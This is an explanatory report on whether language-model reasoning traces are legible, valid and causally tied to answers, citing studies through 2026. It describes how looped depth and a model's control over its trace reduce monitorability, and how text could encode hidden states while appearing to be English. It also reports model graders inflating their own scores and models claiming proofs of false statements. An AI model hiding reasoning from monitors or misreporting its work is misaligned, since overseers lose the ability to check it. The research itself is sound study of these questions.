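Recurrent depth became a public controversy in September 2026. Shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that OpenAI had used the technique in the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computational depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers also said the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

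Raschka thinks Astra is very likely looped, but notes that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it and that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. The monitorability chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention looping. The claim that Astra uses recurrent depth is therefore based on press reports, and Pachocki's comparison is the only stated measure of its extent.

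That comparison is hard to quantify because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* supposes 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra for illustration, and *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses at three or four loops. If GPT-4 did have 120 layers, Pachocki's limit would allow 240 layer applications, which could mean 240 separate layers or 60 layers looped four times.

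Some reports have also exaggerated how looping would affect the trace. Kahn writes that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer. That would be true of a model that did all its reasoning in loops, but Astra writes traces, and OpenAI includes several in the system card.

Astra can do much more without a written reasoning trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute gave both models competition mathematics problems and required an immediate answer. It estimated that Astra succeeds half the time on problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol does so on problems that would take 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

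Extra depth could explain part of this jump. The essay on Astra's architecture cites experiments with open models in which having about 1.3 times as many layers doubled this kind of time horizon. At that rate, doubling the depth would lengthen the horizon about sixfold, not far short of the measured 8.6-fold increase. This argument is weak because the experiments had several confounding factors, added layers probably help more than repeated ones, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much deeper Astra is than Sol. Better training could have produced the same result.

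Redwood Research says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly to Astra's lower monitorability. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain one related finding, Astra's greater ability to control what it writes in its trace. Both claims can be true, since OpenAI's statement doesn't cover the rest of the decline in monitorability.

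There is little reason to worry more about a looped model than about an ordinary one of equal depth, but a developer can raise the number of loops after training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research notes that Pachocki's statement would be true even if Astra's number of loops were adjustable and OpenAI had merely set it low. Geiping and colleagues' model shows that adjusting the number after training can work, but Nanbeige's small gains from a third pass suggest that raising it may not help much. Whether it would help a model of Astra's size isn't public. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

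### When a hidden iteration counts as a step

A loop produces only a list of thousands of numbers, beginning perhaps 0.4, 0.1, 5. Nobody can judge whether the loop is valid without a way to translate those numbers into statements, such as "Ana paid the fee" in the permit question, because only statements can be true or false or follow from premises.

Suppose a decoder translates the state after one loop as "Ana paid the fee" and the state after the next as "Ana has a receipt". Given the rule about receipts, the second sentence follows validly from the first. But the model made that inference only if the translation is right, and a decoder trained on tidy arguments might produce the second sentence because it usually follows the first. A state may also not correspond to any single sentence. It could give some weight to Ana having paid and some to her not having paid, and the definition of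 validity doesn't cover such a state.

The easiest way to decode a hidden state is with the model's own output layers. Geiping and colleagues' stopping rule does this when it compares the next-token probabilities after successive loops. Hao and colleagues made Coconut return to words partway through its reasoning, and found that it was giving weight to several possible next steps at once. The Tiny Recursive Model's output layer can likewise turn its draft answer into a grid after each cycle. These methods show which answers a model gives weight to and when it converges on one, but not why.

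Other methods try to translate more of the hidden state. Google DeepMind researchers studied DiffusionGemma, which refines a whole passage of text over several rounds and passes hidden states from one round to the next. They argued that they could often work out what those states encode. Redwood Research considers such work worthwhile but doubts that it can fully replace written traces, and expects it to become less effective as models grow.

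Natural language autoencoders, which researchers introduced in May 2026, turn a hidden state into a passage of text and then try to rebuild the state from that text. A good reconstruction shows that the passage contains the state's information, but the words may not have their usual meaning, because training rewards any wording from which the state can be recovered. Redwood Research imagines a model that passes such text from one step to the next, with passages long enough for near-perfect reconstruction. The model would appear to reason in English, but its text would work just like a hidden state, and a line such as "Ana paid the fee" might have nothing to do with Ana or the fee.

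## Validity: whether each step follows

A grader can check whether a written step follows from the premises and the earlier steps, but most tests of language models only compare the final answer with an answer key.

Two models with the same score can reason very differently. In *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023) asked models whom a pronoun refers to in short, easy sentences, and then read the models' explanations. On 50 sentences from one dataset, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus each answered 86% correctly when the prompt contained no worked examples. But GPT-3.5's explanation contradicted itself, supported a different answer or reached the right answer by bad reasoning in 60% of cases, compared with 12% for Claude 3 Opus.

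In one example, a model had to say whom "his" refers to in a sentence about an analyst who ran into an attendant "who kept raising his voice". It correctly chose the attendant, but its only reason was that "his" indicates a male person, which could just as well be the analyst. These models are old, and in this test they gave their answers before their explanations, so the percentages are weak evidence about current reasoning traces. They do show that a model can score well on accuracy while often giving reasons that don't support its answers.

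### Checking steps against a formal proof

The strictest way to grade a step is to translate it into logic and have a program check whether it follows. Saparov and He did this in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2023), which introduced the ProntoQA dataset. A program generated each question from a small set of rules about categories, much like the permit question. Many of the categories were invented so that models could not recall the answers from their training data. For example, a model might be told that every wumpus is a tumpus, that tumpuses are not bitter and that Max is a wumpus, and then be asked whether Max is bitter.

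Because the questions used only a few sentence patterns, a parser could turn each line of a model's trace into a formula. The researchers applied a strict standard, which accepted only the deduction rules used in the dataset's own proofs, and a looser one, which also accepted some other sound inferences. The choice of standard matters for leaps such as the one in the permit trace.

GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT mostly wrote valid steps, even when reasoning about fictional creatures such as wumpuses, but they had trouble planning. When several rules applied, a model often took a valid step that didn't lead to the goal, then failed to go back and try another. A reasoning trace can therefore consist of valid steps and still end in a wrong answer or none.

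Both models predate reasoning models, which learn to backtrack, so the planning failure is mainly of historical interest. The method is still the most exact available for its kind of question. It doesn't extend to ordinary mathematical prose, where a parser would fail to read many correct steps.

### Human graders and model graders

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had human experts grade proofs by eleven reasoning models. Each model tried each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a high-school competition that requires full proofs, four times. The four graders had all been on or close to a national olympiad team. Two of them graded each problem, scoring every solution out of 7 points and recording its first error.

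The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and together they produced one perfect solution in 168 attempts. Leading models of the time performed about as well as top human competitors in contests that ask only for a number.

The first error was most often a logical one, such as an unjustified inference. Models also called crucial steps trivial, or checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it held in all of them. This approach works well when only the final number counts. The models almost always claimed success, though two attempts by OpenAI's o3 were notable exceptions.

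On a problem that asked for all integers with a certain property, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number qualifies, then boxed only the number 2 as its answer. This failure looks like a side effect of outcome rewards, which require an answer that a program can find, usually inside a box.

Petrov and colleagues also tried to replace the human graders with models. They gave three models the grading scheme, a correct solution and a sample assessment. Some of the resulting scores, out of 42, were:

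| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |

When o3-mini graded its own proofs, it gave them about 22 times as many points as the humans did. It also rated QwQ's proofs above those of the actual best model, perhaps because QwQ's simpler solutions are easier to follow. o4-mini matched the human scores most closely, but it favored solutions by OpenAI's models, giving them 41.3% more points after adjusting for the human grades.

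A judging model may be more accurate when it looks for only one kind of flaw. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), by Sheng and colleagues, introduced IneqMath, a set of olympiad-level inequalities rewritten so that each has a short answer, such as the best possible constant. One judge checked the answer, and four others each checked the steps for a single fault: a general claim based on a few special values, a logical gap, an unjustified approximation, or a miscalculation. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all five checks.

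Under this standard, OpenAI's o1 solved fewer than 10% of the problems. Across 29 models, accuracy was up to 65.5 percentage points lower than when only the answer was checked. The drop is partly this large because a single fault fails the whole solution, and a fault the judge flagged by mistake would fail it too. But human grading of the USAMO, which used no such judge, also found lower accuracy when the reasoning was checked.

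These results describe models from early 2025, and scores have risen sharply since. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes an evaluation platform called MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. A jury of models graded the solutions, and people then reviewed every one by hand, because model judges still have biases, including a preference for their own work. Six problems are too few to rank models against one another, as the platform's developers point out, but enough to show that a rise from 30% to 98% in a year isn't due to chance.

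Researchers now use human grades to test the models that judge proofs. *QEDBench* (2026) compares seven such models with human experts on university-level proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a similar test from referees' reports on research mathematics, and has the checker first determine whether the proof addresses the assigned problem.

Language models can miss a fatal error in a proof even after repeated checks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro had repaired after an earlier error. Three further reviews by OpenAI's models found nothing wrong, but a separate checking tool, OSVerify, then found an error that broke the proof. OSVerify also found a mistake in each of eleven preprints released by OpenAI. The company's internal review had missed these mistakes, though the main conclusions still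 held. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often repeated reviews miss fatal errors.

Human graders are also limited, mainly by time. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that mathematicians at a meeting in October 2026 complained of papers from AI companies that people can hardly follow. OpenAI had just announced a 1,147-page proof in mathematical physics and was keeping it private while five physicists decided what to do with it. With a machine-checked proof, no one has to trust a human reader, but in another case a team at Cambridge found that the computer-verified version did not match the written paper.

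### How errors accumulate

A long trace can be unreliable even if nearly every step in it is good. If each step holds with probability p, and the steps are independent of one another, the probability that all n steps hold is pⁿ. For p = 0.99 and n = 128,

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28

so a model that gets 99% of its steps right produces a faultless 128-step trace about 28% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 88%. To put it another way, half of all traces still have no error after 69 steps at 99%, and after 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes traces of a given reliability ten times as long.

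The formula assumes that errors stay in the trace. Reasoning models often go back over their work, as R1-Zero did after writing "wait". Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of its steps but corrects nine out of ten errors before building on them. The effective error rate is then 0.1%, and the chance of a sound 128-step trace rises from 28% to 88%, although the model is no better at writing a step the first time. The steps are also no longer independent, because whether a later step holds depends on whether the model caught the earlier mistake.

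Correction works only on errors that the checker can recognize. Petrov and colleagues found that models often used the same wrong strategy in all four attempts at a problem. Voting among such attempts would confirm the mistake. Similarly, three reviews by similar models are worth much less than three independent ones.

Some steps are also harder than others. A proof with 127 easy, correct steps and one missing argument has a step accuracy of 99.2%. At that accuracy, the formula predicts success more than a third of the time, but the proof is worthless if the missing argument is the hard part. An invalid step may also do no harm, as when the reversed permit rule played no part in the conclusion about Ana. Average step accuracy is therefore of little use unless we know which steps the conclusion needs.

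Some errors affect the whole trace. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, had models work out hidden rules from examples in chess, poker, dice games and blackjack. Reasoning models often did worse than models that don't write a trace. They separate three sources of error: splitting the problem into the wrong parts, solving a part wrongly, and summing up wrongly at the end. A model that splits the problem wrongly may solve every part correctly and still fail. Because examples never make a rule certain, the results are better evidence of how mistakes spread than of deductive validity.

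### Research proofs in 2026

Mathematicians set up First Proof to test whether AI systems can prove research-level statements on their own. Contributors supply problems from their own work that they have solved but not published, so that a system can't simply look up the proof. *First Proof* (2026), the paper on the initial batch, argues that the contest questions used in most existing tests don't reflect how mathematicians work.

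That batch, in February 2026, was not formally graded. Between them, AI systems solved at least six of the ten problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, but the organizers found some of the solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

For the next batch the organizers ran the systems themselves and brought in thirty expert referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how at least two referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro worked from one prompt per problem. The other three systems were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times and has it check its work. The editors' verdicts add up as follows:

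| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (nine problems) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

ProofCouncil lost one problem to a technical fault, and faults also corrupted parts of Momus's run. For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a solution in the top two categories, but no system passed more than six. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading the combined result as a score of 70%, because it pools the successes of all four systems.

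A pass doesn't mean that every step was valid. Referees could pass a proof with a real gap by asking for minor revisions, as long as they were sure a competent mathematician could fix it without the correction needing review. Many solutions were put in this category for poor citations, though their mathematics was correct. Like journals, the referees judged whether a proof was easy to repair, which is a looser standard than ProntoQA's and probably a more useful one.

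The referees repeatedly found that the systems explained routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest step. On a problem about matroids, a kind of combinatorial structure, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote clearly until the crucial step, where it gave one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited irrelevant works.

Its attempt at a geometry problem failed differently. It cited a theorem essentially the same as the one it was supposed to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. The result followed easily and validly from the invented theorem, but nobody had established that theorem. A checker that tested only whether each line follows from earlier lines and cited results would have passed the argument.

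In a proof about random processes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (with exceptions of probability zero). The problem was difficult only because of those exceptions. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble spotting the error. Momus twice tried to prove the opposite of the correct result, and UCLA Moonshot once proved a weaker theorem than the one posed. Several rejected solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, which was very rare in the models' solutions to the 2025 USAMO.

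ProofCouncil solved the same random-process problem with a different approach from the human proof, and its approach impressed the referees. It also proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) is a much smaller audit that examines unsupported claims more closely. It covers eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, wrote for three problems from the first batch. All eight were wrong. The audit could not confirm that any citation was fabricated, but each proof relied on at least one important claim that had no proof, which the paper calls premise smuggling. In one proof, the model called a false statement "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and reasoned correctly from it to the wrong answer.

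The audit also tried an automatic detector, which searched for phrases such as "standard argument" and asked a model whether the claim needed support. It caught the problem in four of the eight proofs. It missed those where the model had applied a real theorem outside its conditions without using such a phrase. The percentages mean little with only eight proofs and apparently one person's reading as the reference. The distinction is still useful, because checking whether citations exist can't reveal a claim that cites nothing.

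In October 2026, First Proof tested newer systems on ten new problems. Referees scored correctness separately from exposition and attribution (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). ProofCouncil got nine problems right, GPT-6 Astra got seven with one prompt per problem, and a harness called MerLean got four. Humanize, built on the open model Kimi K3, got none, and each of its submissions contained major errors.

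Wrong proofs received negative scores, so submitting nothing was better than submitting a wrong proof. Anthropic's harness, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. Its output therefore contained two failed proofs, when it could have contained as many as seven if Siege had attempted every problem.

First Proof (2026) reports that, for each problem, at least one system produced a correct solution, leaving aside writing and citations. ProofCouncil produced two more correct proofs than Astra, but its run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra's. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. Failures were clearly rarer than in June, though the problems differ from batch to batch, so part of the improvement could reflect easier problems.

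### Whether models apply rules or imitate reasoning

Some researchers argue that a model is only imitating reasoning, even when its trace is full of valid steps. They say it reproduces patterns from its training data and will fail when a problem departs from them, whereas someone who understood the rule would apply it.

Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University tested this in 2025 by training a model from scratch, so that they knew exactly what it had seen. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes the experiment. The tasks were simple operations on letters. One operation shifted every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, and another moved the letters around within a word, turning APPLE into EAPPL. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

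- **Task:** the model trained on one operation and faced another.
- **Length:** it trained on four-letter words and faced words of three or five letters, or problems with a different number of steps.
- **Format:** the test inputs contained extra meaningless tokens.

Performance dropped sharply each time. When the length changed, the model added or removed characters to match the length used in training. The researchers concluded that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that works best on problems close to the training data.

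The length result is good evidence about that model, because a five-letter word needs no new rule. The task result is weaker evidence, because training on one operation gives a model no information about what the other operation is, and a person with no other experience would fail too. Both results are also limited evidence about a model trained on a large part of the internet, since they come from one trained only on letter puzzles. Few problems lie wholly outside the larger model's training data, and nobody outside the company that built it can say which ones do.

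The study's everyday example is also out of date. A Gemini model reasoned that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that the United States was founded in a normal year. When The Decoder tested the question, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered it easily.

First Proof is a better test of current systems because its proofs were unpublished. Models produced nine correct proofs out of ten, so they don't fail on everything they haven't seen. But Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that systems did best when a problem resembled published results. Three systems solved a problem about triangulated strips, all by adapting, in places line by line, a proof that the problem's author had published for a related question. The author had expected that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could do this fairly quickly, while someone without it might need years.

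When a model adapts a known proof to a new setting, each step must still hold there. Where the steps came from doesn't affect their validity, but it helps predict reliability, because a model that mostly adapts known proofs will be least reliable where no similar proof exists.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, prompted a similar argument. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in small increments. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

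On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and beyond a certain difficulty both kinds failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, even though they had room for longer ones. Supplying the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help. The Apple researchers concluded that the models could not carry out exact procedures reliably.

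In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen argued that the test had mistaken a limit on output length for a failure of reasoning. Fifteen disks require 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, the list would need some 330,000 tokens, far more than the models could output. Lawsen reported that models could write a short program that produced the right moves for 15 disks. The reply contained mistakes. Lawsen wrote it with help from Claude and later said it had started as a joke.

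His other objection was decisive for one of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but the Apple study included such cases and counted every attempt at them as a failure.

Researchers in Spain then repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they restricted River Crossing to solvable cases, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. But on the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could produce the solution in stages. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens, so the output limit can't explain the trouble.

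Accumulating errors partly explain why accuracy collapses on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% of the time with ten and practically never with fifteen. On a graph, this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is equally reliable at every move. Accumulating errors don't explain why the reasoning traces became shorter, which might instead reflect a habit of abbreviating very long lists.

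If errors accumulate, checking each move should prevent the collapse. Meyerson and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They gave each move of a 20-disk puzzle to a fresh call of a small model, supplied the rule for choosing it, and took a vote among several answers. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Models can therefore apply a rule as often as required if something outside the trace catches their errors. The experiment did not test whether a model could find the rule, or keep going for a million moves in a single trace.

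Apple's claim about long procedures in one unaided trace thus holds for the models it tested, but in a weaker form than the paper's title suggests. The research proofs of 2026 don't fit the broader reading that the reasoning is an illusion and breaks down on hard problems. Those proofs are hard because they need an idea, followed by at most a few pages of argument, while the Tower of Hanoi needs no new idea but takes hundreds of moves without a mistake.

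### Belief bias

People tend to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias. The argument that John Paul II resides at the Vatican and is therefore a pope is easy to accept for this reason. To measure the effect, an experimenter pairs valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions and asks people to judge only the logic. In a well-known study from 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard found these rates of acceptance:

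| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People responded to logic, since they accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones whether or not the conclusion was believable. But they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models in *Language Models Show Human-like Content Effects on Reasoning* (2022). The models were more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion agreed with what is generally true. A model learns from text in which most stated conclusions are true, so believability helps it predict how an argument will end, but not whether the argument is valid. ProntoQA removes this clue by using invented categories, such as wumpuses,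 about which there are no existing beliefs. Saparov and He also wrote questions with false rules about real animals, so that the valid conclusion was one a model would otherwise reject.

Belief bias matters most when a model grades steps. A judge that goes by believability will accept a true line in a trace whether or not it follows from earlier lines, and it could accept "everyone who paid the fee holds a permit" because that sounds reasonable. In Petrov and colleagues' study, the model graders often gave points for unjustified reasoning. Belief bias may have contributed, but the study wasn't designed to separate it from ordinary leniency.

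A model may have no firm prior belief about a statement in research mathematics, but a request to prove the statement suggests that it is true. BrokenArXiv, an 87-item test in MathArena, asks models to prove false research claims. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the olympiad, but that models still frequently claim to have proved these false statements.

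## Causal dependence: whether the answer relies on the written steps

A trace can contain only valid steps and still have no effect on the answer. In one of the permit traces, a colleague's hint had determined the "yes" before the model wrote its first sentence. Reading such a trace won't reveal the problem, so researchers edit traces and check whether the answer changes.

An answer can depend on a trace in two ways. The model may be unable to reach the answer without writing the steps, or it may follow whatever the steps contain. A model can show one kind of dependence without the other. For example, it might copy its answer from the last line of a trace even when it could have answered without writing any steps.

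### Four ways to edit a trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four edits that most later work builds on. The study applied them to the reasoning traces of a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tests. The traces averaged four sentences.

The simplest edit is truncation, which means cutting the trace short and asking for the answer immediately. If the answer changes, it depended on the missing text. If it stays the same, the model may have reached it earlier, or the remaining text may contain everything the model needs. Cutting "The answer is yes" from the permit trace probably wouldn't change the answer, because the sentence before it states that Ana has a receipt.

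The researchers inserted an error by having another model write a mistaken version of one sentence, then deleted everything after it and let the original model continue. In one problem, 24% of the people with a television owned at least four. The edit changed this to 20%, and the model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Because 6% was not among the options, it chose 4.67%. A changed answer like this one shows that the model was using the text, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous because the model may have either ignored the error or corrected it.

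Paraphrasing a reasoning trace tests whether its exact wording encodes hidden information that the model uses to answer. Lanham and colleagues reworded the beginning of each trace, had the model write the rest again, and found similar accuracy. That is evidence against such encoding, but a model that ignored its trace would give the same result.

The model did no better with dots in place of the trace than when it answered immediately, so extra forward passes alone could not explain why traces had helped this model. Wei and colleagues had also found that dots gave no improvement.

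The table gives some of the results for truncation and inserted errors. A score of 0 means the edit never changed the answer, and higher scores mean it changed the answer more often.

| Test | Truncation | Inserted error | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
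| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy, the model could answer almost every question without a trace, and editing the trace hardly mattered. More surprisingly, on LogiQA the traces often changed the model's answer but left its accuracy almost the same, so they must have corrected about as many answers as they made wrong. A model's dependence on its trace therefore doesn't show that the reasoning is good. Lanham and colleagues also found that smaller models often depended on their traces more than larger ones, presumably because they could do less without them.

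These tests become less trustworthy when developers use them as training goals. *CRoS* (2026) reports that models rewarded for changing their answers after truncation wrote shorter, less informative traces that often did not derive the answer explicitly. A model with little information has to guess, and guesses change easily, so the score rises even though the trace contributes less to the answer. Rewarding changed answers after an inserted error led models to explore and correct themselves less, as expected, because a model that catches errors scores poorly on this test.

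### Corrupting one step and letting the model continue

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran the error test on a much larger scale. They started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They corrupted one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and deleted everything after it. They then made the model continue from that step, because asking for the answer in a new turn would have let it start again from the question.

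In one example, a shopper with five apples buys three more, and the altered step has her buying seven. The model can then do one of three things:

- ignore the change and conclude that she has eight apples
- point out that the problem specifies three, and recover
- carry on with seven and answer twelve

Jia and Mu collected 21,238 such continuations from Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters, and repeated the experiment on two other small models. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of tasks that earlier language models did badly on. The table shows how often the error reached the answer, with the model's normal accuracy in parentheses.

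| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors spread more on tests where the model was less accurate. Jia and Mu argue that a model can solve an easy problem by a shortcut that bypasses the damaged step, but relies on what the trace contains when a problem is near the limit of its ability. Normal accuracy doesn't fully explain how often errors spread, however. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard were about equally accurate, yet the error reached Gemma's answers more than three times as often.

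The position of the error also mattered. Across all of Gemma's tests, errors early in the trace reached the answer in 33.5% of cases and late errors in 22.5%, partly because an early error has more later steps to affect.

### Separating difficulty from the type of error

On GSM8K, Jia and Mu changed numbers and arithmetic signs. On the other two tests, they inserted false statements in words, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct. The low figure for GSM8K might therefore be due to a weak kind of error, not to the problems being easy.

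To find out, they ran the missing combinations, putting false statements into GSM8K traces and changed numbers into a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. These are the rates at which the error reached Gemma's answer:

| | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or sign | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error spread more on the harder task. The size of the error made little difference. Adding just 1 to a number in the arithmetic task led to a wrong answer 68.1% of the time.

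Jia and Mu then fitted a regression to all 28,584 continuations in their Gemma data. It attributed 98.8% of the explained deviance to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. Deviance measures how badly a statistical model fits the data, so these percentages are shares of what the regression explained, which may be a modest part of the total variation. The 0.8% also understates how much the type of error mattered. On multistep arithmetic, a changed number was more than three times as likely to reach the answer as a false statement, because the task consists of calculating with those numbers. On two other tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects, changed numbers were slightly less likely to reach the answer than false statements.

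Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence for the role of difficulty, because the question format and the kinds of error were the same in every subject. Errors in the written steps carried through to the answer in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where Gemma was 93% accurate, and in 52.2% of cases in college mathematics, where it was 36% accurate.

### Why ignoring and correcting are hard to tell apart

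When the final answer is still correct, researchers have to decide whether the model ignored the error or corrected it. Jia and Mu first searched for words such as "wait", but this method counted some of the inserted text as corrections and missed cases where the model had bypassed the error with a shortcut in its calculation. They then had another language model, Claude Haiku, judge the continuations.

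The judge's verdicts depended heavily on its instructions. Across four versions of the prompt, the share of these continuations labeled as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. In one borderline case, the corrupted step states that "not True" is true, and the model then uses the correct value, false, without mentioning the discrepancy. The model may have rejected the statement, or the statement may never have affected it. The main prompt told the judge to count such cases as corrections. Two people independently labeled 500 continuations and counted most of them as ignoring the error.

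A model that corrects an error in the written steps has used them, while a model that ignores the error may not depend on them at all. Both can answer correctly, so a low rate of wrong answers is weak evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the steps. The rate itself is much more reliable, because the two people never disagreed about whether an error had reached the answer.

Even so, the 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. In a small random sample, human labelers found that the error had reached the answer in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The scoring program had misread some correct answers that were words or letters. The labelers' figure for BIG-Bench Hard was still higher than their figures for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

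### Reasoning models and larger models

The DeepSeek model in Jia and Mu's experiment rarely followed the errors, and they attribute this to reinforcement learning for reasoning. But DeepSeek trained its small distilled models on R1's traces, so any habit of checking came from imitation. Jia and Mu also put the errors into the numbered steps that the model writes after its trace has ended. By then it had probably already worked out the answer, so a low rate of following the errors would be unsurprising even if the answer had depended heavily on the trace.

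Jia and Mu didn't test any model with more than 9 billion parameters. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models, some of them much larger. They gave each model the first few steps of a GSM8K solution with one calculation altered. The accuracy of Ministral 3B, the smallest model, fell from 80% to 22%. GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unaffected. Most of the smaller drops were not statistically significant. The solutions came from the dataset, so a model may have relied on them more or less than it would on its own steps.

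The examples suggest that at least some large models corrected errors rather than ignoring them. In one problem, the altered step calculated 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash used 33 and noted that the partial solution contained a typo. So on easy problems, a strong model can read its trace closely and still reach the same answer when one step is wrong.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, planted a whole flawed argument at the start of the trace. They had OpenAI's o3 write these arguments for 7,186 problems in seven areas, and they tested twelve open reasoning models. Their headline figure is that 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, but this isn't the share of answers that were independent of the trace. To count as faithful, a model had to meet three conditions:

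1. Its normal output never switches from one answer to another without explaining why.
2. Its output after the planted argument doesn't do so either.
3. The planted argument changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its final answer.

Most failures came from the second condition. A typical case is a silent correction, in which the model drops the planted argument without identifying the flaw. The third condition is also a debatable standard for good reasoning, because a model fails it by openly refuting the planted argument and returning to its original answer. The model has clearly processed the text, but by this definition the text had no causal influence.

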